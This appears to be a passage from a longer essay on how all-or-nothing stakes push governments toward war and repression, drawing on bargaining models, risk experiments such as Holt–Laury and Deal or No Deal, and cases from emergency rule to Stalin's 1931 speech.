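Factions within a country can face the same problem. In another of Powell's models, the ruling faction is more likely to keep power if it fights and wins a foreign war than if it settles. The opposition would pay it to keep the peace, but cannot promise to go on paying after taking office. Suppose the country has a 70 percent chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of what is at stake, and the ruling faction has a 50 percent chance of staying in power after a settlement and a 90 percent chance after a victory. If the faction out of power gets only a tenth of the country's wealth, no settlement exists that both the ruling faction and the foreign rival prefer to war. If it gets four-tenths, such settlements exist. So a country whose domestic politics are close to all-or-nothing may be more willing to fight abroad, even if the stakes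 there are ordinary.

### Why a long future can favour war

The usual argument that a long future encourages cooperation, because anyone who cheats today can expect punishment later, holds only if the victim survives to punish the cheater. Fearon describes two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. The threat of retaliation cannot protect them, however long they expect to share the town, because whoever is shot first will be dead and unable to carry it out.

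Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that a long future can be a reason to fight. If doing better than an opponent today makes it easier to do better tomorrow, the gains from winning compound. A peaceful settlement divides what is available now, but each side gives up the chance of a lasting advantage. In a later review, Skaperdas (2006) writes that war can bring the winner growing rewards far into the future, while an armed peace tends to preserve the status quo.

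Whether war pays can depend on how far ahead a government looks. In a simple example, two equally strong states each receive 50 a year and spend 10 of it on arms, leaving 40. A war would cost each of them 60 in damage. The winner would then receive the full 100 every year and could disarm, while the loser would get nothing. With even odds, each state can expect 50 a year after a war, which is 10 more than it has now. It would take six years for that gain to cover the damage, so war is a bad bargain for a government that looks only five years ahead but pays for one that looks beyond six. War would also not pay if the loser could recover within five years, so the choice depends on believing that victory will last. The two states could save the same money and avoid the damage by disarming together, but each would have to trust the other not to rearm.

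The example suits an ambitious leader better than a frightened one. It gives losing everything a payoff of zero, but a leader who dreaded that outcome would not accept an even chance of it just to save on arms. He might accept those odds if he thought his present security could not last.

President Eisenhower considered a version of this argument in 1953. In a letter cited by Powell, he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of being permanently ready to inflict greater losses on the Soviet Union than it could inflict on the United States. Eisenhower thought this readiness would deter an attack, but he feared that paying for it indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government." He then asked whether duty to future generations might require starting the war at the best moment. In Powell's terms, at least one of two patient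 states prefers war if fighting would destroy less than the two together must spend to defend the status quo. Eisenhower's letter is unusual in tracing both conquest and control at home to the same cause, the prospect of an endless armed contest.

### When the prize is large enough to share

A vast prize may also be a reason to share. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, makes this argument about the wealth that advanced AI could produce. He uses "Paretotopian" for a future in which nearly everyone gains greatly. In a 2018 talk, he asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times its present resources. He argued that fighting over them would look silly because cooperation would be a safer way to become much better off. Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, adds that a country that grabs far more than its share gains little of value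 and invites opposition, while one that proposes something fair is more likely to win support.

Suppose that every tenfold increase in a country's resources is worth the same to its leader. A thousandfold increase is three such steps. If it is worth 100, then half of it, a five-hundredfold increase, is worth about 90. Attacking was worth 15 to the leader who found defeat bearable and −105 to the frightened one, so both should take the half. Even if war caused no losses and carried no risk of ruin, a leader who would keep what he already has if he lost would need a 90 percent chance of victory before gambling a guaranteed half for the whole. With only a fourfold increase to divide, he would need 50 percent, so on this assumption a larger prize makes it less sensible to fight for all of it.

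This argument is strong when applied to wealth, which can buy much of what governments want, because each gain in wealth is worth less than the one before. It doesn't apply to rank. If two countries each become a thousand times richer, the one that was second is still second, and a leader who wants his country to be first is no closer to that goal.

It is not true of security either, at least where security depends on relative strength. Two states that grow a thousandfold together are no safer from each other. If one of them takes 60 percent of the gains, it can outspend the other on arms by three to two. The extra wealth may add little to its consumption and still give it a decisive military advantage. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the theory, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) call one form of this problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him alone. In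 this trap, a payment that makes the recipient stronger can lead to larger demands.

Carefully dividing what is in dispute might still prevent war. Powell reports Fearon's result that two states can avoid war through a long series of small concessions, even though each one strengthens the side that receives it, as long as no single concession abruptly shifts the odds of victory. Giving up a mountain pass might shift them abruptly, and so might handing over the first working superintelligence. Abundance would also help if both countries could spend it on defences that hold even against a richer attacker.

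Compromise helps least where the parties want incompatible things for the whole world. Someone who believes that every nation must live under one faith, or that no capitalist state may survive, does not get half of what he wants from half the world. Baliga and Sjöström cite research on sacred places whose claimants will accept nothing short of complete victory, and note that pride or ideology can rule out even settling a dispute by coin toss. Better information does not help in such cases. Powell argues that Britain became readier for war in 1939 because it grew surer of what Hitler wanted in the East. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

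## Experiments on how people behave when stakes rise

The frightened leader in the previous section compares his odds and concludes that attacking is his best bet. Real people may react to high stakes differently. Economists have tested parts of the argument in experiments with real money, some of which increase the size of a gamble, while others let one player fight another for a lasting advantage.

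Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 people at three American universities ten choices between a safe lottery and a risky one. Most were students, and some taught at business schools. The safe lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, both lotteries had a 10 percent chance of paying their higher prize. That chance rose by 10 percentage points with each choice, reaching 100 percent in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would take the safe lottery four times and then switch to the risky one.

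Participants chose the safe lottery about 5.2 times on average. Holt and Laury then multiplied the prizes by 20 for some groups, by 50 for another and by 90 for another, and paid in cash. The average number of safe choices rose to 6.0, 6.8 and 7.2, respectively. At the highest scale, the risky lottery paid $346.50 or $9. Six of the 18 people offered it chose it only when the larger prize was certain, so they turned down a 90 percent chance of $346.50 even though the safe lottery was worth about $136 less on average.

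Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, objected that everyone had made the low-stakes choices before the high-stakes ones, which might have exaggerated the effect. In a 2005 reply under the same title, Holt and Laury tested this with 216 undergraduates at the University of Virginia, most of whom made choices at only one prize level. Those playing for 20 times the original prizes still made more safe choices, averaging 6.7 against 5.7 for those playing for the original prizes.

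These results count against the simplest version of the claim, that people become reckless whenever a lot is at stake. But anyone who refused the gamble was sure to go home with money, much like a secure country that turns down a chance at an empire. A leader who believes everything is at stake doesn't think he has a safe option, and Holt and Laury did not test what people do without one.

Holt and Laury also tested imaginary prizes. In the 2005 experiment, multiplying hypothetical lottery prizes by 20 barely changed people's choices, raising the average number of safe choices from 5.6 to 5.7. The participants apparently failed to imagine how cautious real money would make them. These results are a reason for caution about surveys and war games, including the RAND exercises on AGI, because participants risk nothing and may recommend gambles they would refuse in office. However, Holt and Laury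 offered only gains, and people may misjudge themselves differently when they face losses.

### Prospect theory and the fear of decline

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between risks. They proposed that people judge a result as a gain or a loss from some reference point, often what they have now, and that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The first million lost also hurts more than the second, so someone about to lose a million anyway may risk losing two for a chance of losing nothing.

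Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008), in *Deal or No Deal?*, write the value of a result $x$, judged from a reference point $R$, as

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} (x-R)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x > R \\ -\lambda (R-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \le R. \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases, and an $\alpha$ below 1 means each additional unit gained or lost matters less than the one before. Tversky and Kahneman later estimated $\lambda$ at 2.25 and $\alpha$ at 0.88.

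Suppose that a country can have 50 units of power for certain, or can fight for 100 and end up with nothing if it loses. A leader who cared only about the average result would fight if his chance of victory was above 50 percent. In prospect theory, his answer depends on what he is used to:

- If the country has 50 now, victory would gain 50 and defeat would lose 50. The loss counts 2.25 times as much, so he fights only if his chance of victory is above 69 percent.
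- If the country has 100 now and peace would reduce it to 50, he must choose between a certain loss of 50 and a gamble on losing either 100 or nothing. He fights if his chance is above 46 percent.

The choices lead to the same results in both cases, but the declining power will accept much worse odds. Stressing impending loss should therefore encourage gambling, while offering a great prize to a country content with what it has should not. This fits the view that fear is more likely than ambition to turn a cautious regime towards conquest.

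An enormous prize could still tempt the contented leader to fight. If he would gain ten times as much from victory as he would lose from defeat, he fights when his chance of winning is above 23 percent. That is cautious, since he would gain on average by fighting at any chance above about 9 percent.

Prospect theory adds little to the most extreme version of the all-or-nothing belief, because a leader who is certain to lose everything by waiting has reason to gamble on war whatever his attitude to risk. The theory matters more for a leader who expects to lose only part of what he has, such as one whose country will slip from first place to second. He might accept the decline if he compared the average outcomes of war and waiting, but he may gamble because he can't bear a sure loss.

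### Contestants who had already lost

In the television show "Deal or No Deal", a contestant picks one of 26 closed briefcases, each containing a different prize. She opens the others in stages, learning which prizes are not in her own. After each stage, a "banker" offers to buy her briefcase, and she either accepts or keeps playing. Post and colleagues studied 151 contestants from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. The average prize was about €400,000 in the Dutch version, which had a top prize of €5 million, and about €25,000 in the German version.

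A Dutch contestant called Frank opened the briefcase containing the last large prize, and the average of the prizes left in the game fell from €102,006 to €2,508. He refused an offer of €2,400, and then another that exceeded the average of the remaining prizes. At the end he refused €6,000, took an even chance of €10,000 or €10, and got €10.

Frank was an extreme case of a common pattern. In the Dutch shows, contestants whose luck had been neither very good nor very bad accepted 31 percent of the offers they received. Those who had lost their best prizes accepted only 14 percent, although the banker made them relatively generous offers. Unusually lucky contestants also gambled more than the middle group, accepting 25 percent of offers. They were playing for more, so small remaining prizes, which might have made the losers bolder, can't explain the whole pattern. Post and colleagues suggest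 that lucky contestants feel they are playing with someone else's money. A leader might similarly become bolder after a few easy conquests, even if he isn't afraid.

To separate the effect of luck from the effect of prize size, Post and colleagues staged the game in a classroom at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, with a host and a noisy audience. Forty students played for an average prize of about €40, and another 40 for about €400. The two groups behaved almost identically. On average, both stopped in the same round, and the best offers they refused were about 82 percent of the average remaining prize. In the game with smaller prizes, students who had been unlucky accepted 3 percent of offers, compared with 21 percent for students who had been neither lucky nor unlucky.

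This is hard to reconcile with Holt and Laury's finding that larger sums made people more cautious. The difference may arise because people judge a sum against what they expected. The students in Rotterdam could see from the board of prizes what counted as a lot of money, whereas Holt and Laury's participants may have compared the large prizes with their modest earnings from other tasks in the same session. Other studies of the show also disagree. According to Post and colleagues, an analysis of the British version found no sign that losses counted more than gains, and an analysis of the Italian version found that contestants were nearly indifferent to risk when playing for small amounts but cautious when playing for large ones. But neither Holt and Laury's experiments nor the Rotterdam games suggest that larger sums alone make people gamble more.

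Contestants' choices on the show support the part of prospect theory that deals with losses people have already suffered. Kahneman and Tversky thought that a person who had not "made peace with his losses" would accept gambles he would otherwise refuse. This describes Frank, and it might describe a government that wants to recover a lost province. A government that fears a future defeat hasn't lost anything yet. Prospect theory still predicts that it will gamble if it compares the future with its present position, but the show provides less direct evidence for that.

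### Fighting now for a lasting advantage

Unlike the game-show contestants, the 72 students in *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) had a rival to fight. They played a game about a declining power, in which two players have a dollar to divide in each period. The first player proposes a split. If the second rejects it, both pay 20 cents and the computer draws a winner, who receives the whole dollar in that period and every later one. The second player has a 70 percent chance of winning the draw in the first period, but only a 30 percent chance afterwards. After each period, the computer decides at random whether the game continues.

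Half the students played with a 30 percent chance of another period. For the second player, fighting at once was worth an average of 80 cents, and accepting an offer of 73 cents was worth about the same. The other half played with a 70 percent chance of another period, so the second player had more to lose by becoming weak. Fighting at once was now worth $2.13. Accepting was worth only $1.56 even if the first player offered the whole dollar, because a weak player could expect only small shares in later periods. On these figures, the second player should reject every offer in the 70 percent game but accept a good one in the 30 percent game.

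The difference between the groups was in the predicted direction but much smaller than predicted. Each group of students played the game against a series of opponents and then went through the series again. The groups barely differed the first time. The second time, players rejected 63 percent of first offers in the longer game and 51 percent in the shorter one, a difference that is only weakly significant ($p = 0.08$ on a one-sided test). Many rejections in the shorter game may have been sensible, because the average offer was only 63 cents. Among offers of at least 70 cents, players rejected 61 percent in the longer game and 35 percent in the shorter one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Tingley thinks the students needed practice to understand how much their later weakness would hurt them.

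In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in a game where neither player is in decline. Two equally strong players compete for 100 points a round, and each must spend 30 on arms. If both agree to split the prize, each is left with 20. If either chooses to fight, the fight destroys 30 points and the computer picks the winner with even odds. The winner is left with 40 points in the first round and gets all 100 in every later round, because he no longer needs arms. The loser loses the 30 points he spent on arms and never receives anything.

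The students made one choice per opponent, knowing the chance that each further round would take place.

| Chance of another round | Average value of splitting | Average value of fighting | Students who chose to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% |

Because one player could start a fight alone, peace was rarer than the last column suggests. Judging by the figures, about half the pairs fought when there was no chance of another round, and about nine in ten fought when the chance was 75 percent.

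Between the 50 and 75 percent versions, the average advantage of fighting grew from 15 points to 75, but the share of students who chose to fight rose by only three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the increase came when fighting went from being the worse choice on average to the better one. The order in which students played the three versions may also have mattered. In the session that began with no future and lengthened it step by step, the share rose from 22 to 51 to 73 percent. In the session that went in the opposite order, the share was about the same in the 50 and 75 percent versions.

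The two games show that people with no grudge against each other will often fight if winning brings a lasting advantage. They give less support to the claim that fear makes leaders aggressive. The students in Los Angeles had little to fear from peace, since it would have left both players as strong as before. Fighting attracted them because the winner could stop paying for arms and keep the whole prize. That is closer to greedy expansion, or conquest for its rewards. Tingley's declining player is a better model of a frightened state, and the overall effect in that game was weaker. But the games differ in too many other ways to show that greed is the stronger motive.

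The Los Angeles result may also depend on the game's rule that a fight always destroys 30 points. *The Costs of Conflict*, which reports an experiment based on an earlier version of this work, argues that cooperation is more likely if the damage depends on how heavily the two sides are armed. That seems a better description of war between nuclear powers. McBride, Skaperdas and Tsai (2014) apply similar reasoning to lawsuits in *Why Go to Court?*, arguing that going to trial can be rational despite its costs and risks, even when neither side is mistaken about the other.

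### Students and heads of government

A president or a party secretary might behave differently from the students in Tingley's experiment. Tingley cites research by Mintz and colleagues in which different groups of participants looked for different information when deciding about a conflict. He expects that experienced decision-makers might grasp the logic of shifting power sooner and so match his model more closely than his students did. He also notes that his students leaned liberal, and that conservatives tend to support preventive action more than liberals do. A more conservative group might therefore fight more often in both versions of his game. He sees no reason why the length of the future should matter less to conservatives, but he did not test this.

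Holt and Laury's experiment provides a little evidence about older and more experienced people. In the sessions with prizes up to 20 times the original, about a third of participants were business students and 17 percent taught at business schools. Neither age nor being on the faculty significantly affected how cautious people were. But business professors have not spent their careers competing for power, and the people who succeed in that competition may be unusually willing to take risks.

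Leaders also decide for others. They may take more risks because most of the people who die will be others, or fewer because they will have to answer for the result. The game-show contestants were slightly like leaders, since they decided in public and could consult friends or relatives. Most of the laboratory participants chose alone and risked only their own winnings.

### What the games leave out

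No participant in these experiments could lose much. McBride and Skaperdas gave each student in their first two sessions $6 worth of points at the start to prevent bankruptcy, and losing a fight cost 75 cents of that. Even Frank, who lost his chance at a fortune, went home €10 richer.

The students also fought many times. In Los Angeles each met at least 12 opponents, and a student who lost everything to one of them started over with the next. Someone in that position can reasonably care only about their average result, because good and bad luck will partly cancel out. A leader who risks his country's existence gets only one attempt. If that makes him more cautious, the games exaggerate how readily he would fight.

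Both conflict games kept the players anonymous and gave them little chance to talk. The instructions in Los Angeles used the neutral words "split" and "flip" instead of telling students they were going to war. These designs remove hatred and national pride, which might make fighting more likely outside the laboratory. They also remove guilt and any chance to reassure an opponent or bargain over disarmament. Tingley suggested letting opponents talk in later experiments to see whether talk alone could prevent the fighting.

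The most important omission from these games is mutual ruin. The worst outcome for a player is losing the contest, and in the Los Angeles games the winner always ended up better off than if both players had split the prize for the same number of rounds. The games therefore cannot test whether the risk of ruin still deters leaders who think defeat would be just as bad. Researchers could add a small chance that fighting wipes out both players' earnings, although the risk of losing money in an experiment is a poor substitute for the risk of death.

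The experiments by Tingley and by McBride and Skaperdas also changed what players stood to gain. They show how people respond when the future really is more valuable, not how they respond when a leader or adviser merely describes it that way. To test the effect of that framing, an experimenter would have to keep the odds and payoffs the same, tell only some players that the contest would decide everything, and see whether those players fought more. Testing the claim about total control at home would require a different game, in which a player facing an outside rival could also silence critics on his own side.

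## How unlimited stakes are used to justify total control at home

A government can justify silencing its opponents by pointing to what it hopes to build, or to what it fears will happen if it fails. Philosophers have mostly attacked the argument from hope:

1. The goal is worth more than anything that reaching it could cost.
2. The government's opponents endanger the goal.
3. Therefore the government may do anything to them that protects the goal.

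If the first premise is true, the second needs very little evidence. Suppose an official believes that a perfect society would be worth as much as saving ten billion lives. By his reasoning, killing 1,000 dissidents would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of reaching that society by more than one in ten million. Nobody can estimate political chances that precisely, so in practice a feeling that the dissidents are in the way may be enough to justify the killings to him.

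The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a version of this argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He argues that a utopia would make everyone happy forever, so its value is infinite, and the deaths of a few million people to achieve it can seem justified. Pinker adds that people who know about the plan and still resist it seem infinitely evil, because they appear to stand between humanity and infinite good. Believers may then see repression as deserved punishment as well as a precaution.

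Berlin (1988), in *On the pursuit of the ideal*, described the same belief with the proverb about breaking eggs to make an omelette. If a revolution could make mankind just and happy for ever, no number of broken eggs would be too many. Berlin attributed this faith to Lenin, Trotsky and Mao. He replied that the perfect society cannot exist even in theory, because liberty conflicts with equality, and justice with compassion, so nobody can have all of each. He also argued, in a passage that the website Philosophy Break quotes, that children who inherit the freedom and prosperity their grandparents longed for face new problems created by the old solutions. In a later address, which Schneiderman (2014) quotes, Berlin said he could see any number of broken eggs but no omelette.

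The argument that good things conflict is a strong reply to someone who promises a perfect society. It is largely ineffective against a leader who only wants his country to survive, because he can agree with it and still think survival outweighs every other good.

### Why the suppression would be total

Popper's *Utopia and Violence* (1948) explains why a government with such a goal would go beyond jailing a few opponents. Popper was criticising the idea that rational politics must begin with a blueprint of the ideal state and then find the means of reaching it. Because science cannot settle which ideal is best, people who disagree about it will often fail to persuade one another, and those who believe in one blueprint have to win over or crush those who believe in another.

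Reaching the ideal also takes decades. If people changed their minds halfway, the sacrifices already made might turn out to have served the wrong aim. The planners can keep the aim constant only by suppressing criticism and, as far as possible, erasing the memory of rival ideals. Even a church or newspaper that isn't trying to overthrow anyone threatens the plan, because it may change what people want. The planners therefore have a motive for total control, even if they began with kind intentions.

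Leaders who think time is running out also conclude that they need total control, because they want to prevent delay and courts and parliaments are slow. Their reason differs slightly from that of Popper's planners, who suppress changes of mind because their plans take a long time to carry out.

Popper wanted governments to fight concrete evils such as poverty, disease and illiteracy, because people agree about these much more easily than about ideals. He also thought no generation should have to suffer for the happiness of later ones, which rules out the official's calculation about the dissidents. But military defeat is a concrete evil too, and Popper accepted that people may resist aggression by force. He wanted institutions that could distinguish aggression from resistance, and noted that nobody is a good judge in his own case. A leader who believes that everything is at stake is judging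 his own case, and will probably describe most of what he does as resistance.

### Singer's warning about human extinction

Popper was speaking in 1947, soon after the defeat of Nazism and the invention of nuclear weapons. The philosopher Peter Singer has since applied a similar argument to people who want to prevent human extinction. Singer's *The Hinge of History* (2021) was a response to Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had argued that humanity might begin to settle the galaxy this century, and that if it does, present choices could determine whether enormous numbers of people live over billions of years. The philosopher Derek Parfit had earlier called our period "the hinge of history".

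Singer granted that this could be true. But he worried that, compared with billions of years of civilisation, every present problem apart from extinction shrinks to almost nothing, while almost any act that improves the odds of survival can seem justified. He recalled that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of all history had given Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis had killed and enslaved people for the sake of a "Thousand-Year Reich". Singer did not accuse anyone who now worries about extinction of wanting atrocities, and he noted that Marx had never imagined terror in his name either. He advised people to reduce the risk of extinction in ways that also help people alive now and in the near future.

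The replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people discuss this concern, were mostly critical. One reader thought relieving poverty was very unlikely to reduce the risk of extinction as much as work aimed directly at that risk. Another objected that Singer's argument would count against any morality that ranks some problems above others. Somebody could have warned the young Singer that his concern for billions of suffering farm animals might lead to violence against people, and he would presumably have carried on. This reader also knew of no prominent researcher on existential risk who had recommended violence. A third objected to the choice of comparison, because concern for future people also resembles the movements that extended moral concern to people whom society had ignored.

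Ranking problems by importance doesn't by itself lead to atrocity. But preventing extinction differs from reducing animal suffering, where a campaigner against factory farming can succeed on one farm and fail on the next. Extinction happens only once, and preventing it is supposed to be so valuable that harm to any number of living people seems small in comparison.

### Moral limits and doubt

Defenders of the concern can answer that some acts are wrong whatever their results. One reader of Singer's essay pointed out that firm moral rules would forbid atrocities on principle, whereas a utilitarian forbids them only because he expects them to do more harm than good. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on extinction risk, warns in *The Precipice* (2020) against feeling licensed to do whatever it takes, partly because one person who acts without integrity could damage the whole cause. That reason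 would not stop somebody who expected to keep his crime secret, so a firm rule seems safer.

Even firm rules may have exceptions, however. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argues that civilians have a right not to be targeted in war, but that a government may override this right in a "supreme emergency", such as the one Britain faced when a Nazi victory seemed close. Walzer meant the exception to be extremely rare, but a leader who believes that everything is at stake thinks he is in such an emergency.

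Another answer is to doubt one's certainty that the present is decisive. MacAskill, one of the best-known advocates of concern for the distant future, argues in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2021) that the present is probably not the most important time in history. The idea that it is was very unlikely before anyone looked at the evidence, and he thinks the evidence is too weak to overcome that low starting probability. People's ability to influence events has also been growing, so later generations will probably have more of it.

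This sort of doubt lowers the stakes, but often not enough to rule out killing. If the official in the earlier example thought there was only a 1 percent chance that his perfect society was worth ten billion lives, and that it was otherwise worth nothing, he would still value it at 100 million lives. He would kill the 1,000 dissidents to raise the chance of achieving it by one in 100,000.

Doubt about whether repression works is more useful. If killing the dissidents is as likely to lower the chance of success as to raise it by the same amount, the expected benefit is zero, however valuable the goal. If the killing is slightly more likely to lower that chance, the goal's value becomes an overwhelming reason to leave them alone. There is good reason to think it might be, since critics point out mistakes that a government would rather not notice. In a related reply to the charge that concern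 for future people breeds fanaticism, Prindle Institute (2022) argues that the best way to help them may be to improve the world now, because spreading good values and building juster societies could make them better at handling crises.

### When fear makes repression seem rational

A ruler doesn't need a utopia to reach the same conclusion. Suppose he suspects that a group may try to overthrow him. He thinks it will do so with probability $p$, he would lose $L$ if it did, and repressing the group costs him $C$. If repression always works, he should strike first when

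$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If a leader would lose 10 by repressing a group and 100 by leaving a real threat alone, he strikes once he thinks the chance of a threat is above 10 percent. If the threat would lose him 1,000, he strikes at anything above 1 percent, although the group is no more dangerous than before. Better surveillance or obedient machines can also lower the threshold by making repression easier. If they reduce what he loses by striking from 10 to 1, the threshold for a threat that would lose him 100 also falls to 1 percent.

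In *The Rationality of Fear*, political scientists de Figueiredo and Weingast (1999) explain why ordinary people follow leaders into ethnic violence that leaves most of them worse off. In their account, a leader who is about to lose power has an interest in provoking a conflict, and his followers cannot tell whether he or the other group is responsible for it. They know he may be lying when he blames the other group, but if that group might kill them, even a small chance that he is telling the truth can be enough to make them support him.

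Their cases include the breakup of Yugoslavia. Croatia's 1990 constitution stopped describing Serbs as one of the republic's constituent peoples, and many Serbs remembered the Croatian fascist state that had murdered their relatives in the Second World War. A Serb in Croatia could distrust Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader, and still think it too dangerous to ignore him. Lake and Rothchild (1996) also trace intense ethnic conflict mainly to groups' fears about the future, which activists and politicians build on.

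A leader may therefore get support for repression by convincing people only that an attack is possible and that the result would be terrible. This is easier than convincing them that an attack is likely, and the claim is harder for an opponent to disprove.

Most of the victims at such low thresholds will be innocent. Suppose a ruler knows that exactly one of his 100 army officers is plotting a coup, but not which one. Removing an officer is a loss of 10 to him, so removing all of them is a loss of 1,000. He could instead send them to a court, which never convicts an innocent man but misses the guilty one a tenth of the time. Each trial is a loss of 2. If a coup would be a loss of 2,000, the court is the better choice, because trials, removal and the remaining risk add up to an average loss of 409. If a coup would be a loss of 10,000, his average loss from using the court rises to 1,209, so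 he removes all 100 officers, although he knows that 99 are loyal.

Any court that takes care to protect the innocent will let some guilty people go. Governments usually accept this, but very high stakes can make it look reckless. Finding a better court would help, but a leader who expects a catastrophe soon may not think he has time.

The calculation holds only if repression removes the danger. Repression may instead create enemies among the victims' relatives and colleagues. If it raised the chance of a coup from 1 percent to 2 percent, it would leave the ruler worse off, and the more he stood to lose in a coup, the worse off he would be. The loss that makes him want to strike first would then be a reason for restraint. Rulers do not always see this, partly because frightened officials have little reason to tell them.

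### Persuading others to suspend the rules

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival in order to win acceptance for exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker argues that something the audience values, such as the nation or the faith, will perish unless the government acts at once and outside the normal rules. Securitisation succeeds only if the people who could object, such as a parliament or the voters, accept the argument. The threat may be real or invented, and the speaker may not believe in it.

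President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, saying he was protecting the country from North Korean communists and "anti-state" forces at home. Parliament voted within hours to end it, and the Constitutional Court later removed him from office.

On 30 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely, according to *Pandemic Backsliding*, a brief from V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy. The same law allowed prison sentences of up to five years for reporting about the virus. V-Dem judged that 48 countries had a high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic. In *Autocratization and States of Emergency*, Dagan and Benvenisty (2026) compare Hungary and South Korea with India, Turkey and Venezuela, and associate the use of emergency powers with faster democratic erosion.

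About 90 percent of the world's constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. A leader who wants exceptional powers can therefore usually ask for them legally. This lets researchers study what tends to happen afterwards.

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020; published in *Comparative Politics* in 2021), Lührmann and Rooney matched records of declared emergencies in 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 with V-Dem's democracy ratings, which come from thousands of country experts. They looked for periods of substantial democratic decline and found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

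That is a relative increase. If 2 in 100 democracies would normally begin to erode in a given year, a 75 percent increase would raise the number to 3.5, and most democracies would still get through the emergency without beginning to erode. An earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), put the increase at 59 percent. Both versions show an increase, but the difference between them is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

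Lührmann and Rooney also described the earlier results in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency* (2019), an article for the website Good Authority. They identified 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down, and accounted for other influences such as economic development and inequality. Where a substantial decline coincided with a state of emergency, 86 percent of the democracies eventually collapsed. This figure leaves out emergencies that passed without such a decline, so it doesn't measure how often emergencies destroy democracies.

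Turkey is Lührmann and Rooney's main example. After soldiers attempted a coup in 2016, President Erdoğan declared a state of emergency, which under the constitution allowed him to issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. Lührmann and Rooney add that even if the opposition wins the next election, it may be reluctant to give up emergency powers that would help it secure its own position.

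It is hard to know how much of this the emergencies caused. A declaration of emergency may be a sign that a democracy is already in trouble. An attempted coup, for example, could lead to an emergency and also damage democracy in other ways. A president who has already decided to get rid of his opponents may declare an emergency because it gives him a lawful way to do it. The emergency did not give him the motive, but he might have failed without it. Controlling for wealth and inequality cannot rule this out, because no dataset records what a president privately intends.

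The study also counts declarations rather than beliefs. Governments declare emergencies over floods and riots, and Trump declared one in 2019 to get money for a border wall. To test the effect of an all-or-nothing framing, a researcher would have to compare leaders who claimed the nation's existence was at stake with leaders who used the same powers in a lesser crisis.

Other routes from danger to repression may matter more than emergency powers. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorist attacks weaken democracies mainly by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding democratic politics. A country could therefore lose much of its freedom through fear without declaring an emergency.

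### Stalin's ten years

On 4 February 1931 Stalin spoke to a conference of Soviet industrial managers. The 1930 plan had required output to rise by 31 to 32 percent, but by his figures it had risen by 25 percent. The managers had now promised a 45 percent increase for 1931, and some people were asking whether the country could slow down.

Stalin (1931), in *The Tasks of Business Executives*, said that the pace of industrialization could not be slowed. He listed the Mongols, Turks, Swedes, Poles, British, French and Japanese who had beaten Russia, and blamed every defeat on its backwardness. He said the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten. "Either we do it, or we shall go under," he warned, or in another translation, "we shall be crushed".

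Stalin also appealed to hope. He said Soviet citizens had obligations to the workers of the whole world, and he placed these above their obligations to their own country because success would free the entire working class. A manager who accepted both the threat and the promise in the speech would have believed that failure meant destruction for the Soviet Union and continued oppression for everyone else.

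In the speech, Stalin also connected the foreign danger with enemies at home. He blamed some of industry's troubles on "wreckers", engineers he accused of sabotage, and said that enemies abroad kept making them offers. He cited two recent trials, which historians generally consider fabricated. He also claimed that no other government had such support from workers and peasants. Widespread sabotage would be surprising under such a popular government, but he attributed it to the class struggle and a lack of vigilance. Such explanations let a government treat every missed target as evidence of more enemies.

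When Stalin told managers in this speech to interfere in everything, he was telling them to study technology and look into all the affairs of their factories. He did not call for arrests. The policies that brought most of the suffering had already begun. An introduction to *The Situation in the Soviet Union* (1929), a speech by Rykov, the head of the Soviet government, gives the order of events. Stalin personally oversaw the collection of grain from the peasants in January 1928. Later that year Rykov and two other leaders, Bukharin and Tomsky, spoke against the grain collection, collectivisation and the pace of industrialisation, but by the end of April 1929 they had lost.

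The speech of 1931 therefore cannot have caused the turn to forced industrialisation, though the belief behind it might have. Lenin had already written in 1917 that Russia must either perish or overtake the advanced countries, and Soviet leaders had warned of war in 1927, when Britain broke off diplomatic relations. Stalin may have been stating the motive he had all along, or excusing what he had already done. Either way, he used the speech to argue that anyone who proposed a slower pace was in effect proposing that the country be beaten.

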